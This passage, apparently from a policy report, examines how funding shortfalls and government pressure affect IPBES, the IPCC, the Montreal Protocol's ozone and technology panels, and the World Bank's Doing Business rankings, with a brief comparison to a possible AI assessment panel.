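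These were closing speeches, in which people rarely criticise their hosts or colleagues. Dziba had also presented the platform's budget and fundraising efforts to the same governments earlier that week. The Nature-based Solutions Initiative's *At the interface of science and policy* (2026), by a team that attended as observers, is somewhat more independent. It describes authors on the stage accepting or rejecting each edit based on the evidence, and concludes that the result was rigorous. But it attributes the approval to more than 150 governments. IPBES had that many members, but two days earlier the secretariat had reported on the credentials of only 99 taking part in person.

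The participants were probably right about clarity. Governments asked for definitions of technical terms such as "potentially disappeared fraction of species", and the authors added them. But the summary became less informative about the sector figures, despite general praise for the process. During the argument over subsidies, one observer worried about the "IPCC-ification of IPBES", meaning that its negotiations were becoming as political as the climate panel's.

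### An additional government review

At the end of the session, the plenary decided to give governments an additional review of the next two assessments, one on monitoring biodiversity and one on planning the use of land and sea. Both are "fast-track" assessments like the business one, which took a little over two years instead of the usual four. Some participants had complained that the shorter schedule gave governments too little time to comment.

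More written comments could make the approval sessions calmer, because authors can check a proposal against the literature more carefully at their desks than in a late-night session. If IPBES publishes the comments with the authors' replies, outsiders will also see more easily who asked for what.

But the additional review covers the chapters as well as the summaries, and readers need the chapters to check whether a summary has been weakened. The authors can still reject comments on the chapters. But if they soften a chapter to avoid a fight later, the summary will match it, and readers who compare the two will find no discrepancy. The review will also favour governments with enough staff to read hundreds of pages twice. The plenary plans to consider the two summaries one after the other in late 2027, partly to help small delegations, but they will still have no more people to read the drafts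 beforehand.

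## Budget shocks at the biodiversity and climate panels

Member governments postponed three planned assessments at the IPBES plenary in Bonn in March 2017, after contributions fell short of the budget. The assessments were to cover the sustainable use of wild species, the different ways people value nature, and invasive alien species. Assessments already under way continued, including the global one that governments approved in Paris in 2019.

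A year later, in Medellín, the plenary allowed work on wild species and values to start in 2018 and work on invasive species to start in 2019. The funding shortage therefore delayed the first two by about a year and invasive species by about two. The governments that chose the delay had also contributed too little money to avoid it.

The delay probably mattered most for invasive species. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *12th Session of the IPBES Plenary and Stakeholder Day* (2026) reports that the platform approved the wild species and values summaries in July 2022, but the invasive species summary only at a session that ended in September 2023. Governments therefore didn't have the invasive species assessment in December 2022, when they adopted the Global Biodiversity Framework, which includes a target to halve the rate at which invasive species arrive and establish themselves. The pandemic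 also slowed the platform, so money was not the only cause, but an assessment that began in 2017 and took the usual four years would have been ready in time.

### IPBES after the American withdrawal

IPBES has 153 members and depends on voluntary contributions to its trust fund. The European Union, Germany and Britain stood out among the cash donors in 2025, with Britain giving £1.3 million. At Manchester in February 2026, the plenary, with the agreement of members that pay nothing, noted "with concern" how few members contribute and how slowly their number is growing.

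A month before the Manchester session of IPBES, the United States, a founding member, announced that it would leave IPBES, the IPCC and dozens of other international bodies. David Obura, the chair of IPBES, told the session that it needed to raise another $2.5 million a year. He linked this gap to the American withdrawal, but he defined it as the difference between the budget and current spending, so it may have other causes too.

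At the session, Japan pledged $200,000, Britain £500,000 and France an extra €300,000, which together come to roughly $1.2 million, or half of one year's gap. That total overstates the help, because only the French money was clearly additional and the British pledge was less than half of what Britain had given the year before, although Britain may give more later. The plenary also invited companies and foundations to contribute. Company money could fill the gap, but it would be awkward for a platform that has already had a dispute over authors from the pesticide industry.

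Members then decided not to start a new assessment. The platform's expert panel had listed four possible subjects: pollution, poverty, cities and climate change. Pollution was the clear favourite, but the panel and the bureau advised waiting, and governments agreed. Money was one reason. They also wanted governments to use the finished assessments more, and needed time to consider an external review of the platform's work. IPBES already had three assessments in progress, including a second global one due in 2028, so members might well have waited even with a full trust fund.

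The decision still delays a pollution assessment, because the plenary will not return to the question until the second half of 2027. On the ordinary four-year schedule, the assessment could not appear before late 2031. A separate UN panel on chemicals, waste and pollution might publish one sooner, but at the time of the Manchester session it still lacked basic institutional arrangements.

Delegates also discussed shorter formats, such as synthesis reports and technical papers, and the implications of publishing work without government approval. A shortage of money could therefore push IPBES toward reports whose wording governments do not negotiate. Governments would then have less power over the text, but they might also be less interested in using it.

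### Who pays for the IPCC

The IPCC (2025) recorded 5.3 million Swiss francs of income for 2024 in its October 2025 budget paper, from 26 countries, the European Union and two UN bodies. The other 169 member governments gave nothing that year. Some of them pay every few years, but by mid-2025 only 62 countries had ever paid into the IPCC's fund.

| Contributor | Francs in 2024 | Share of 2024 income | Francs from 1989 to mid-2025 |
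|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,445,000 | 27% | 53.4 million |
| France | 611,000 | 12% | 11.3 million |
| Norway | 527,000 | 10% | 9.7 million |
| Germany | 306,000 | 6% | 12.1 million |
| Japan | 243,000 | 5% | 6.1 million |
| European Union | 40,000 | 1% | 12.6 million |
| China | 18,000 | 0.3% | 285,000 |
| Russia | 0 | 0% | 300,000 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0% | 27,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0 | 0% | 16,500 |
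| India | 0 | 0% | 0 |

These figures understate Japan's support. Since 1989, Japan has also given about 41 million francs for a unit that helps countries count their greenhouse gas emissions. With that money included, Japan has given nearly as much as the United States, but most of its contribution was earmarked for this one technical task and could not have funded chapters on other subjects.

The panel has lost American money before. The United States gave almost 2 million francs in 2016 and nothing in 2017, the first year of the first Trump administration. Climate Home News reported at the time that the European Commission, Australia, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and Britain had all said they were willing to pay more, and the accounts show that some did. In 2017 Switzerland's recorded contribution rose from 100,000 francs to 365,000, and Britain's rose from 139,000 to 597,000, though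 Britain was to pay about half of that over the next two years. Japan's stayed the same and Australia's fell. Norway and Sweden, not on that list, each gave over 300,000 more than the year before. The panel's total income rose slightly.

In 2018 France promised 4.7 million francs over several years, and the United States resumed paying at about a fifth of its old level. The US contribution was back above a million francs by 2021.

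### The second American cut

Other governments did not repeat the rescue in 2025. In a paper on fundraising, the IPCC (2026) put that year's income at 3.8 million francs, the lowest since at least 2010. This was almost exactly what the panel had received in 2024 excluding the American contribution, so the other donors had kept their total steady but had not covered the loss. According to the Lowy Institute's *An IPCC funding crisis threatens the Asia Pacific*, the panel's chair, Jim Skea, pointed out that the missing sum was small enough for a handful of willing governments to cover.

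The American cut accounts for only about a quarter of the fall in the panel's income since 2023, though it is the usual explanation. Income dropped from 8.8 million francs in 2023 to 5.3 million in 2024, while the United States was still paying. Most of that drop came from the European Union, whose recorded contribution fell from 3.1 million francs to 40,000. The EU tends to give in large, irregular amounts, so this may reflect the timing of its grants rather than a decision to give less, but either can leave a fund that relies on a few donors short of money.

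The panel spent 6.9 million francs in 2025 and covered the shortfall from savings, which fell to 14.7 million. The secretariat expects to need 8.8 million in 2026 and 9.8 million in 2027, when more authors will be meeting. If income stays at 3.8 million and spending goes as planned, the savings will run out by the end of 2028, before the current reports are complete. In June 2026, PINA, a Pacific news agency, reported that the panel had so far received only 19% of its approved budget for the year.

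Under the secretariat's most severe savings plan, every meeting from 2027 would be online, and the panel would stop editing, translating and printing its new reports. It could then operate on its 2025 income. The plan would not formally change the scientific work, but most of the trust fund pays for people from developing countries and economies in transition to attend meetings, so they would lose the most.

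The United States withdrew people as well as money. In February 2025, neither US officials nor Kate Calvin, then NASA's chief scientist and the American co-chair of the mitigation group, attended the climate panel's session in Hangzhou. Reccessary's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* lists her absence as one sign of a wider American retreat. NASA also ended its contract for the technical support unit that helped the group's authors.

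The group kept some support because it has another office in Malaysia. Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden earmarked money for that office, as the United States had done in 2023 and 2024. American scientists could still take part because the IPCC lets observer organisations nominate authors. In 2025, an alliance of universities hosted by the American Geophysical Union used this route to nominate Americans. This would have been harder at IPBES, which reserves most places for government nominees.

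### The dispute over dates

At six sessions in a row, from Istanbul in January 2024 to Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments have failed to agree when the IPCC should publish its next three reports. The dispute is about the second "global stocktake", a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a UN climate conference in late 2028. Delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the choice to four schedules, which Bomzan (2026) sets out in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

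| Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |
| May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |

All four would deliver the physical science report by May 2028. The governments disagree about the reports on impacts and mitigation, which deal more with who needs help and who should cut emissions.

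Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028, so that governments can use them in the stocktake. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state told Carbon Brief that the reports were "the science we need back home to help us save lives and livelihoods". According to Skea's options paper, a later schedule could also leave the authors with outdated literature and cause some of them to drop out.

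India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya want more time. India told the session it was concerned about the "meaningful participation" of scientists from developing countries, and said the panel's job was broader than serving one review. Saudi Arabia argued that a compressed schedule would lead to overlapping reviews and crowded approval sessions, which governments with few staff could not follow properly. Russia asked for enough time to prepare and review final drafts, and thought the risk of losing authors was minimal. Kenya wanted any timetable to ensure that developing countries were well represented.

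Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, adds China to the countries that resisted the earlier dates.

The practical objections deserve some weight. The panel selected its authors only in August 2025, so the earlier schedules would give them about three years. Some IPBES members also complained that the fast-track business assessment allowed too little time. The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, before the impacts or mitigation report would be ready under any of the four schedules, so even the fastest would help only with the political stage at the end of that year.

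But the panel's own co-chairs, who have to organise the writing, proposed publishing all three reports in 2028. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported after the October 2025 session in Lima that supporters and opponents of a delay both claimed to be defending the inclusion of developing countries. The island states and the least developed countries, which have some of the smallest delegations, mostly want the earlier dates, so it is doubtful that a delay would serve developing countries as a whole.

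Saudi Arabia and Russia export oil and gas and would benefit if governments carried out the stocktake without a new report on cutting emissions. This gives them a motive but does not prove that their stated reasons are false. Kenya has no comparable interest but reached a similar position.

### How the dispute reached the budget

A timetable determines how many meetings the panel must pay for and in which year, which is an ordinary reason to settle it before the budget. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin made this point after the March 2026 session in Bangkok. The timetable was not on the draft agenda for that session, but Saudi Arabia insisted on adding it. According to Carbon Brief, Saudi Arabia warned that putting the matter off risked "a scenario in which the budget would not be approved", though this could have been either a forecast or a threat.

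The panel's leaders had anticipated the problem. According to a report of the IPCC's executive committee from early 2026 (IPCC, 2026), two co-chairs asked for reassurance that they would have access to the money for a meeting of authors planned for early 2027. They also suggested holding the autumn session earlier to leave more time for the budget. Governments had worked around the same difficulty in Lima by approving enough money for work to continue through 2026.

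In Addis Ababa, countries could not agree on another stopgap budget. Some objected to proposals because they seemed to favour one timetable, since paying for three approval sessions in 2028 would have helped one side and leaving them out would have helped the other. Skea suspended the talks on the Friday evening and called the result a "profound disappointment".

The panel still had money, but its agreed budget ended in December. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate and IPCC author, wrote that without a new one the secretariat "is not allowed to use the money it has". It could not have paid for authors' meetings, panel sessions or much of its own daily work.

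India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have together given the trust fund about 344,000 francs since 1989, or 0.2% of its income. Any one of them could have kept the secretariat from spending the rest by withholding its vote, which nobody else could have replaced. The United States has given far more than any other country, but it has never stopped the panel's work by withholding money, because other donors or savings made up the difference.

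Berwyn (2026) reported in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* that the scientists writing the reports were worried enough to publish an open letter about the funding and the timetable. Skea told Inside Climate News in April that he had no "existential angst" about the panel's finances, but by December he was calling the situation "existential".

### The December compromise

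Governments met again online in the first three days of December and agreed on a budget early on the 4th. The budget was about 10 million francs, according to La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas*. A French diplomatic source said that opponents of the 2028 dates had first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work. They dropped the proposal when China changed its position and they faced a coalition of countries from five continents.

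Carbon Brief also describes the budget that governments approved as partial, and Skea called it a "severe compromise". One of the outlet's journalists had heard that the decision allows work to continue until the next session, in Singapore in March 2027, but defers other important steps. The two accounts are compatible if the opponents had originally wanted something narrower. Carbon Brief noted that Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, called the panel's cheerful press release "misleading". He accepted that work could continue, "but under very difficult conditions".

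The meeting was held online, as the secretariat plans to hold others to save money. More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand about unreliable electricity and internet connections. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, said that fewer than ten African countries were able to take part. If that is right, most African countries were absent when governments decided the panel's budget. An approval session held online would have fewer African delegates to question or defend individual sentences.

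### Findings, subjects, people and dates

No one has shown that a budget shock changed either panel's findings. It is too early to tell whether the recent American cut will affect the IPCC's, because the IPCC has not approved a summary since the payments stopped in 2025. IPBES approved one at Manchester, and governments weakened parts of it, but the published accounts of those talks do not connect the changes to money.

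The first Trump administration's cut is a better test of whether authors would soften their findings to win back lost money. The United States paid the IPCC nothing in 2017 and about a fifth of its earlier amount in 2018. The IPCC approved its report on 1.5°C of warming that October, and the American government disliked the result enough to oppose "welcoming" it at the climate conference two months later. This was still not a hard test, because other governments had already replaced the missing money and most of the authors did not depend on the trust fund for their salaries. They would be under more pressure now.

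Budget shortages have had a clearer effect on which subjects are assessed. In 2017, IPBES postponed work on three subjects because it was short of money, and in 2026 a lack of money was part of the reason that work on pollution was still on hold. In 2017 governments protected work that had already begun and postponed the rest, as most organisations would, and none of these delays looks like an attempt to suppress a subject. But readers could not have told from the finished assessments that subjects were missing, and a general shortage would be convenient for a donor who wanted to avoid one.

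Money also affects who does the work. Calvin's group lost an American support unit, and its remaining office relies on gifts from a few rich countries. If the IPCC moves its meetings online to save money, authors from countries with poor internet connections will find it harder to influence the drafts. This could change the findings without any government asking for it, since the authors who take part decide which studies and examples to include.

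The dates of the next IPCC reports depend much more on consensus among governments than on money. A full trust fund would not have settled the timetable, and governments agreed on the 2027 budget without settling it. In April, Skea said that all three reports could be published by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. They have now put the decision off until March 2027, so the governments that wanted later dates may get them without persuading the others.

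## The ozone panels: assessment without line-by-line approval

Governments that belong to the Montreal Protocol receive an assessment of the ozone layer at least every four years, but they have no vote on its wording. The treaty requires them to convene panels of experts before they review its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. They endorsed four panels in 1989 and merged two a year later, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff.

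The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the ozone layer and the gases that damage it. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers how the extra ultraviolet radiation from ozone loss affects people, crops and wildlife. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises on whether industries can manage without a controlled chemical, and at what cost.

### How scientists agree the summary

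Governments have some influence over the science panel before the writing begins. They decide its terms of reference, endorse its co-chairs and can list subjects they want it to cover. The co-chairs and a steering committee of scientists then choose the lead authors.

*Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) website for the latest edition, names four co-chairs: Lucy Carpenter of the University of York, Bonfils Safari of the University of Rwanda, David Fahey of NOAA and Kenneth Jucks of NASA. According to NOAA's timetable, they began in 2024 by circulating a discussion paper to other scientists, and chapter teams formed early in 2025. Outside reviewers commented on a first draft that autumn and a second in April 2026.

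The authors drafted the main messages of the executive summary in March 2026. The panel met in Geneva for five days in July to review the summary. The scientists were to send the finished summary to the secretariat in September and the full report at the end of December. The timetable has no session at which governments negotiate or approve either document.

A government that dislikes a sentence can therefore complain only after it is published, and can ignore it when negotiating the treaty's controls. At the IPCC, the same government could hold up the summary until the wording changed.

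Scientists can write long summaries even without government editors. The panel's original terms of reference, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, called for a ten-page executive summary, but the 2026 summary has 55 pages. Ozone scientists have more to cover than they did in 1989, including a chapter on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, but the growth is still a reason not to attribute all the extra words in the climate summaries to governments.

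### Who pays for the ozone assessments

About 60 of the treaty's nearly 200 members owe a share of its trust fund under an agreed scale. The Ozone Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026) puts the cost of assessment work for all three panels at $435,000 in 2026, about 7% of the fund's budget. Most of this pays for experts from developing countries to travel to meetings. The budget has no line for authors' salaries.

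The United States is responsible for 22% of the 2026 contributions. At the end of April it had paid none of that and owed another $700,000 from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Trust funds for the Vienna Convention* (2026). Its total debt of $1.9 million was more than a third of all unpaid contributions. China had not yet paid its $1.1 million for 2026 but owed nothing from earlier years. Many governments pay later in the year.

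The fund's income is unreliable despite the agreed scale. From 2015 to 2025, the fund collected an average of 73% of each year's approved contributions in the year they were due, and the secretariat has recently been drawing on savings to cover the shortfall. If collections run at 70% and nothing else changes, the savings will run out in 2030, the year the next assessment is due.

One of the secretariat's options for saving money was to replace the panels' annual progress reports with one every four years. Governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 chose milder measures, such as a shorter negotiating session and an online presentation by the technology panel. None of these measures affects the science assessment produced every four years, which costs the fund so little that a few governments could cover the cost if the United States stopped paying.

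The fund's accounts leave out most of the assessment's cost. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) hosted the Geneva meeting and publishes the report jointly with the UN Environment Programme, NOAA, NASA and the European Commission. National agencies and universities employ the authors, and national agencies run most of the satellites and ground stations that supply the measurements.

### Reliance on American agencies

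Two of the four co-chairs work for the American government. The 2026 chapter on scenarios and information for policymakers has two lead authors, both of whom also work for the American government, according to NOAA's author list. The Chemical Sciences Laboratory in Colorado, the part of NOAA where Fahey works, runs the assessment's website and provides authors as well as editorial and support staff.

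Senator Cantwell's office (2025) listed that laboratory among the closures in the White House's budget proposal for 2026, along with NOAA's Global Monitoring Laboratory, which measures ozone-depleting gases around the world. Congress kept the research office that includes both, but the White House proposed abolishing it again for 2027. A House committee voted to keep it with 2% less money, and by late July the Senate had not introduced its own bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026). NOAA's administrator, Neil Jacobs, told Congress that much of the internal research would move to other parts of the agency and that the cuts would fall mainly on outside researchers.

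The agencies have had trouble getting even the money that Congress approved. In April 2026, a pause in grant funding forced the Global Monitoring Laboratory to send staff home, according to Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing*. They returned after the government released the money on 16 April. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, wrote in *The Trump Administration Threatens NOAA—Again—as Extreme Weather Looms* that half the laboratory's employees would otherwise have lost their jobs by mid-May. NOAA as a whole had about 1,200 fewer full-time posts in 2026 than in 2024.

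None of this stopped the 2026 assessment. The panel held its July meeting, the executive summary is online, and the full report is still due this month. But the assessment relies mostly on measurements from earlier years, when the agencies had more staff, so a gap in measurements now would do more damage to the next edition.

The ozone layer varies a lot from year to year, so scientists can tell a bad year from a failing recovery only if they have long, unbroken records. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was among the smallest in decades. Weather then caused a greater loss of ozone in 2026, although NOAA (2026) found that the long-term recovery was still on track.

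Those records are becoming harder to keep. The network of ground stations is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). NASA's Aura satellite, which supplied data for the 2026 assessment, is running out of fuel. Scientific American's *Three NASA Climate Satellites Are Dying. There’s No Plan to Replace Them* reports that some instruments on Aura and two other ageing satellites have no immediate replacement.

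The measurements also let scientists check what governments and companies report. In 2018, NOAA scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical once common in insulating foam, had been rising although countries reported almost no production. A year later, researchers used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Many other parts of the world had no station close enough for them to locate a similar source.

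A similar problem has since arisen with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty also controls. The science and technology panels told governments in Kigali that the amount in the atmosphere was still inconsistent with reported emissions. Governments asked the science panel for more analysis and encouraged one another to share data. However, they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The panel was free to report the discrepancy, but without more stations it will struggle to find the cause.

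An American government that wanted to weaken the assessment could therefore do so without a vote on the summary, by closing a laboratory or letting a satellite record end. The panels would then have to report, honestly, that they were less certain. The proposed cuts also cover climate, ocean and weather research, so they don't appear to be aimed at ozone findings, but they could have the same effect on the assessment.

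### The technology panel and its industry members

Governments do not negotiate the technology panel's reports either. They have more influence over who writes them, because they nominate many of the panel's members. Some of those members work in the industries the treaty regulates. The panel's rules require members to serve as individual experts and take no instructions from governments or employers.

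The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's work is also closer to decision-making. Its earlier terms of reference, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V*, stated that it "analyses and presents technical information". Governments replaced them in 2012, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* now include "recommendations when specifically requested". Both versions bar the panel from recommending policy, but the distinction between technical advice and policy advice is thin in practice. In 2026, for instance, the panel estimated how much money developing countries would need over three years to comply with the treaty, and the governments that nominate its members then had to negotiate the funding.

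The case for including industry experts is stronger for the ozone panels than for IPBES or the UN AI Panel. In the late 1980s, electronics companies used large quantities of CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and many thought they could not do without it. Engineers from some of those companies joined the panel's solvents committee and helped to show, as atmospheric chemists could not have, that factories could clean the boards with water-based products or stop cleaning them altogether. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a history of the treaty, Edward Parson gives the technology assessments much of the credit for how quickly governments tightened the treaty's controls.

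But those engineers' employers had reasons to want a replacement for the solvent. The treaty was going to restrict it anyway, so a company that found a replacement early could save money, and chemical companies hoped to sell alternatives. Industry experts are less likely to help when their employers would do better if no alternative existed.

The division between the two panels is not strict. Helen Walter-Terrinoni, who sits on the technology panel and works for an association of air-conditioning and refrigeration manufacturers, also co-wrote the science panel's 2026 chapter for policymakers. Her knowledge of how companies use the gases is relevant to that chapter, and her employer's members have a commercial interest in what governments do with it. Scientists from universities and public agencies wrote most of the rest.

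### The methyl bromide exemptions

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Governments added it to the treaty in 1992. In 1997, they agreed that developed countries would stop using it by 2005, apart from exempt uses such as treating goods in quarantine.

They also allowed exemptions for "critical" uses. To qualify, a government had to show that losing the chemical would cause a significant market disruption and that users had no technically and economically feasible alternative. Economic feasibility depended on costs and yields on particular farms, and the growers who wanted the exemption had most of that information.

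American growers' associations applied for methyl bromide to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which reduced the amounts and combined them into a national request. The technology panel's methyl bromide committee reviewed each country's request and recommended an amount. The committee had members from universities, agriculture ministries and companies that sold or applied fumigants. The member governments made the final decision.

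For 2005, the United States asked for 39% of its 1991 use. The legal limit in 2003 and 2004 was 30%, so American farmers would have been allowed more in the first year of the ban than in the year before. The committee accepted most of the request. Governments could not agree on the request at their regular meeting in 2003 and called the treaty's first extraordinary meeting for the following March. There they granted 35% but limited new production to 30%, with the rest taken from stocks. A later addition raised the total to about 37%.

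In that round, governments were somewhat stricter than the experts, because European countries in particular did not want a ban to begin with an increase. In the following round, the United States asked for 37% for 2006, and the committee at first recommended considerably less. American officials disputed the assumptions behind the reduction, the committee reconsidered the request, and a second extraordinary meeting settled on 32%, which was more than the committee had first recommended.

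In response to the dispute, governments in 2004 required the committee's members to disclose their interests every year and asked for more expertise in agricultural economics. They also decided that the committee should submit its standard assumptions, such as how much gas a grower needs per hectare, for their approval.

More disclosure was a clear improvement. Having governments approve the assumptions is harder to defend as a way of protecting experts' independence. A government that can negotiate the standard dose can change the recommendation without editing it, because the committee calculates the recommendation from that dose. There is still a reasonable argument for the rule, since growers in different countries should be judged by the same standard and should know it before they apply.

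Brian Gareau, a sociologist who observed the negotiations, sees the episode as a retreat from the treaty's earlier caution. In *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), he argues that the exemptions put the profits of particular growers, especially Californian strawberry farmers, ahead of protecting the ozone layer. The test of market disruption let the United States treat a loss of competitiveness as a reason to keep using the chemical, and let American officials use growers' information to challenge the committee's judgement.

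Gareau's account explains the delay well, but it does not show that industry members caused it. The sharpest conflict was between the committee and the United States, which wanted more methyl bromide than the committee would recommend. If industry members had controlled the recommendations, the United States would have had much less to object to. Those members may still have made the committee more generous, particularly in the first round. Testing that would require a record of what each member argued.

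The exemptions also shrank. The American allowance fell to about 13% of the 1991 amount in 2010 and to less than 1% in 2016, the last year the United States received one. The committee was still reviewing a few requests from other countries in 2024, and in Kigali governments decided that it usually needs to report only every two years. American growers thus used the chemical for more than a decade longer than governments had promised, but the committee kept recommending reductions and growers eventually stopped using it in their fields.

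### Why the science panel stayed independent

The science panel passes some of the usual tests of independence, though this does not prove that it stayed independent because governments do not edit its reports. It has reported emissions that embarrassed governments, and several of its authors have criticised the treaty's exemptions. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026), written by scientists including the 2026 policy chapter's two lead authors, examines chemicals that companies use as raw materials to make other products. The treaty leaves these uses unrestricted because governments assumed that only about 0.5% of the amount produced would escape.

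That is awkward for every country with a large chemical industry, including the United States, which employs both lead authors. Governments had postponed a decision on the same exemption in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The paper appeared in a journal, so it shows what the scientists were willing to publish under their own names, not what the whole panel would accept. But scientists who have published such results would find it hard to leave them out of an assessment a few months later.

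Freedom from line-by-line approval may have helped the science panel, but it was not enough to prevent disputes over the technology panel. Governments did not edit the technology panel's reports on methyl bromide either, yet they still fought over its members, assumptions and advice. Other features of the ozone problem may also have mattered, and comparing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the treaty's original target, with methyl bromide helps to separate them.

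| Possible explanation | CFCs | Methyl bromide | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments do not edit the reports | Yes | Yes | Yes, for both international assessments |
| Settled science | Soon after the treaty | Broadly, by the 2000s | No |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the most capable models |
| Available substitutes | For most uses | Disputed for some crops | No |
| Narrow question | Yes | Yes | No |

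Settled science only partly explains why the ozone panels could work without line-by-line approval. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, scientists had known about the Antarctic ozone hole for only two years and still disagreed about its cause. The evidence against CFCs became overwhelming soon afterwards, which made the panels' later work easier. By the 2000s, few people in the methyl bromide dispute denied that the gas damaged ozone, but they still fought over exemptions. New questions have also kept arising, such as how much of the chemicals used as raw materials escapes.

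A few companies also made most of the world's methyl bromide, so the number of producers does not distinguish the two cases. Having few producers makes a ban easier to enforce and leaves negotiators fewer companies to persuade. But it does little to help the experts if thousands of users, with their own representatives in parliament, insist that they need the product.

The availability of substitutes comes closest to explaining the difference. Once companies could replace CFCs at a reasonable cost, a finding that CFCs were dangerous threatened fewer people, and governments had less reason to attack the scientists who reported it. Strawberry growers, however, expected to lose money, so their government challenged the experts who thought the growers could switch.

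Narrow questions helped both panels, but they helped the science panel more. It can answer most of what governments ask by measuring gases and modelling the atmosphere. The methyl bromide committee's question was just as specific, but the answer depended on growers' costs and on how large a loss a government thought they should bear. The answer also determined how much methyl bromide each country could use. An expert who recommends a number of tonnes for a named country will face more pressure than one who reports the state of the stratosphere.

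AI shares only some of these advantages. Only a few companies make the most capable models, which would make an agreement easier to enforce, as with CFCs. But researchers disagree about how likely the most serious risks are, and the assessments cover subjects as different as cyberattacks and employment. No developer can switch to a safer product that does everything its current models do, although some researchers are trying to design one. Companies and governments that expect to profit from AI therefore have more reason to contest an unwelcome finding than CFC producers had once they could sell substitutes.

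AI assessors also have no equivalent of air sampling. Ozone scientists could discover the CFC-11 emissions without the manufacturers' cooperation because the gas had spread through the atmosphere. AI assessors can test released models themselves, but they usually need a developer's cooperation to study unreleased models or learn how the company trained its models. Their position is closer to that of the methyl bromide committee, which had to judge growers' needs largely from the growers' own figures.

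The comparison also depends on what governments ask an AI panel to do. A panel that reports on the general state of the evidence has a job like the ozone scientists'. If governments asked it which models are safe enough to release, or which companies should be exempt from a rule, it would be making recommendations about particular products. It could then face the kind of fight that strawberry growers started, even if no government edited its text.

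## Pressure through money: the World Bank's business rankings and the WHO's cancer agency

There is better evidence of a link between money and findings at the World Bank and the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) than at the climate, biodiversity and ozone panels, where the link is mostly inferred. In 2017, World Bank staff raised China's place in the *Doing Business* rankings while the bank was asking its members for more capital. Later that year, members of the US Congress threatened IARC's funding over its finding on a weedkiller.

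Both bodies differ from the science panels discussed so far. The World Bank is a lender, and its own employees compiled the rankings. IARC, the WHO's cancer agency, is a research institute that also invites outside scientists to judge whether particular substances can cause cancer.

### How China's rank changed

Each country's *Doing Business* rank depended on its scores on measures such as the time it took to start a company or pay taxes. In June 2020, people inside the bank reported irregularities in the data. The bank's own review confirmed them, and in January 2021 it hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who had changed the figures and why. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) presents the findings from the firm's review of 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former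 employees.

From mid-2017 to April 2018, the bank's managers negotiated an increase in its capital, the money that members put in to support its lending. They feared that at least one important member would reduce its commitment. China and others worried about how the bank would recalculate each member's ownership share. Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, oversaw the campaign with its president, Jim Yong Kim. She told the investigators that the bank would have been in "very deep trouble" if the campaign had missed its goals.

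China had ranked 78th in the previous edition. From May 2017, senior Chinese officials complained to Kim and others that this did not reflect the country's reforms. By October, the ranking team had a final draft that put China 85th. Its score had improved, but the scores of countries ranked near it had improved more.

On 16 October, one of the team's leaders approved the report for printing. The next day, Kim's aides asked the team's leaders how to improve China's rank. The leaders replied that the figures were accurate, but the aides told them to calculate the effect of adding Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. On 18 October, Georgieva took over. She rejected the Hong Kong idea for political reasons and criticised the bank's country director for mismanaging its relationship with China. She also asked for a test of another method, which would have counted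 only the better of Beijing and Shanghai. This method would have raised other countries' ranks too.

The senior director responsible for the bank's research then recommended publishing the real numbers with an explanation. Instead, Simeon Djankov, a founder of the rankings who was advising Georgieva, worked with the team's leaders to find figures that were open to "reasonable question" and could be changed with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about its effect, and no other country had the same law, so giving China more credit for it would not change any other country's score.

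The team changed three figures, which raised China's score by almost a point and its rank by seven places, back to 78th. The bank published the report on 31 October.

Outsiders who compared the draft with the published report could not have worked out what had happened, because the change on secured loans would have looked like a reasonable reassessment. The emails and interviews showed that the team had started with a better rank as its goal and searched for figures that would produce it.

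### How closely the evidence ties the change to the capital talks

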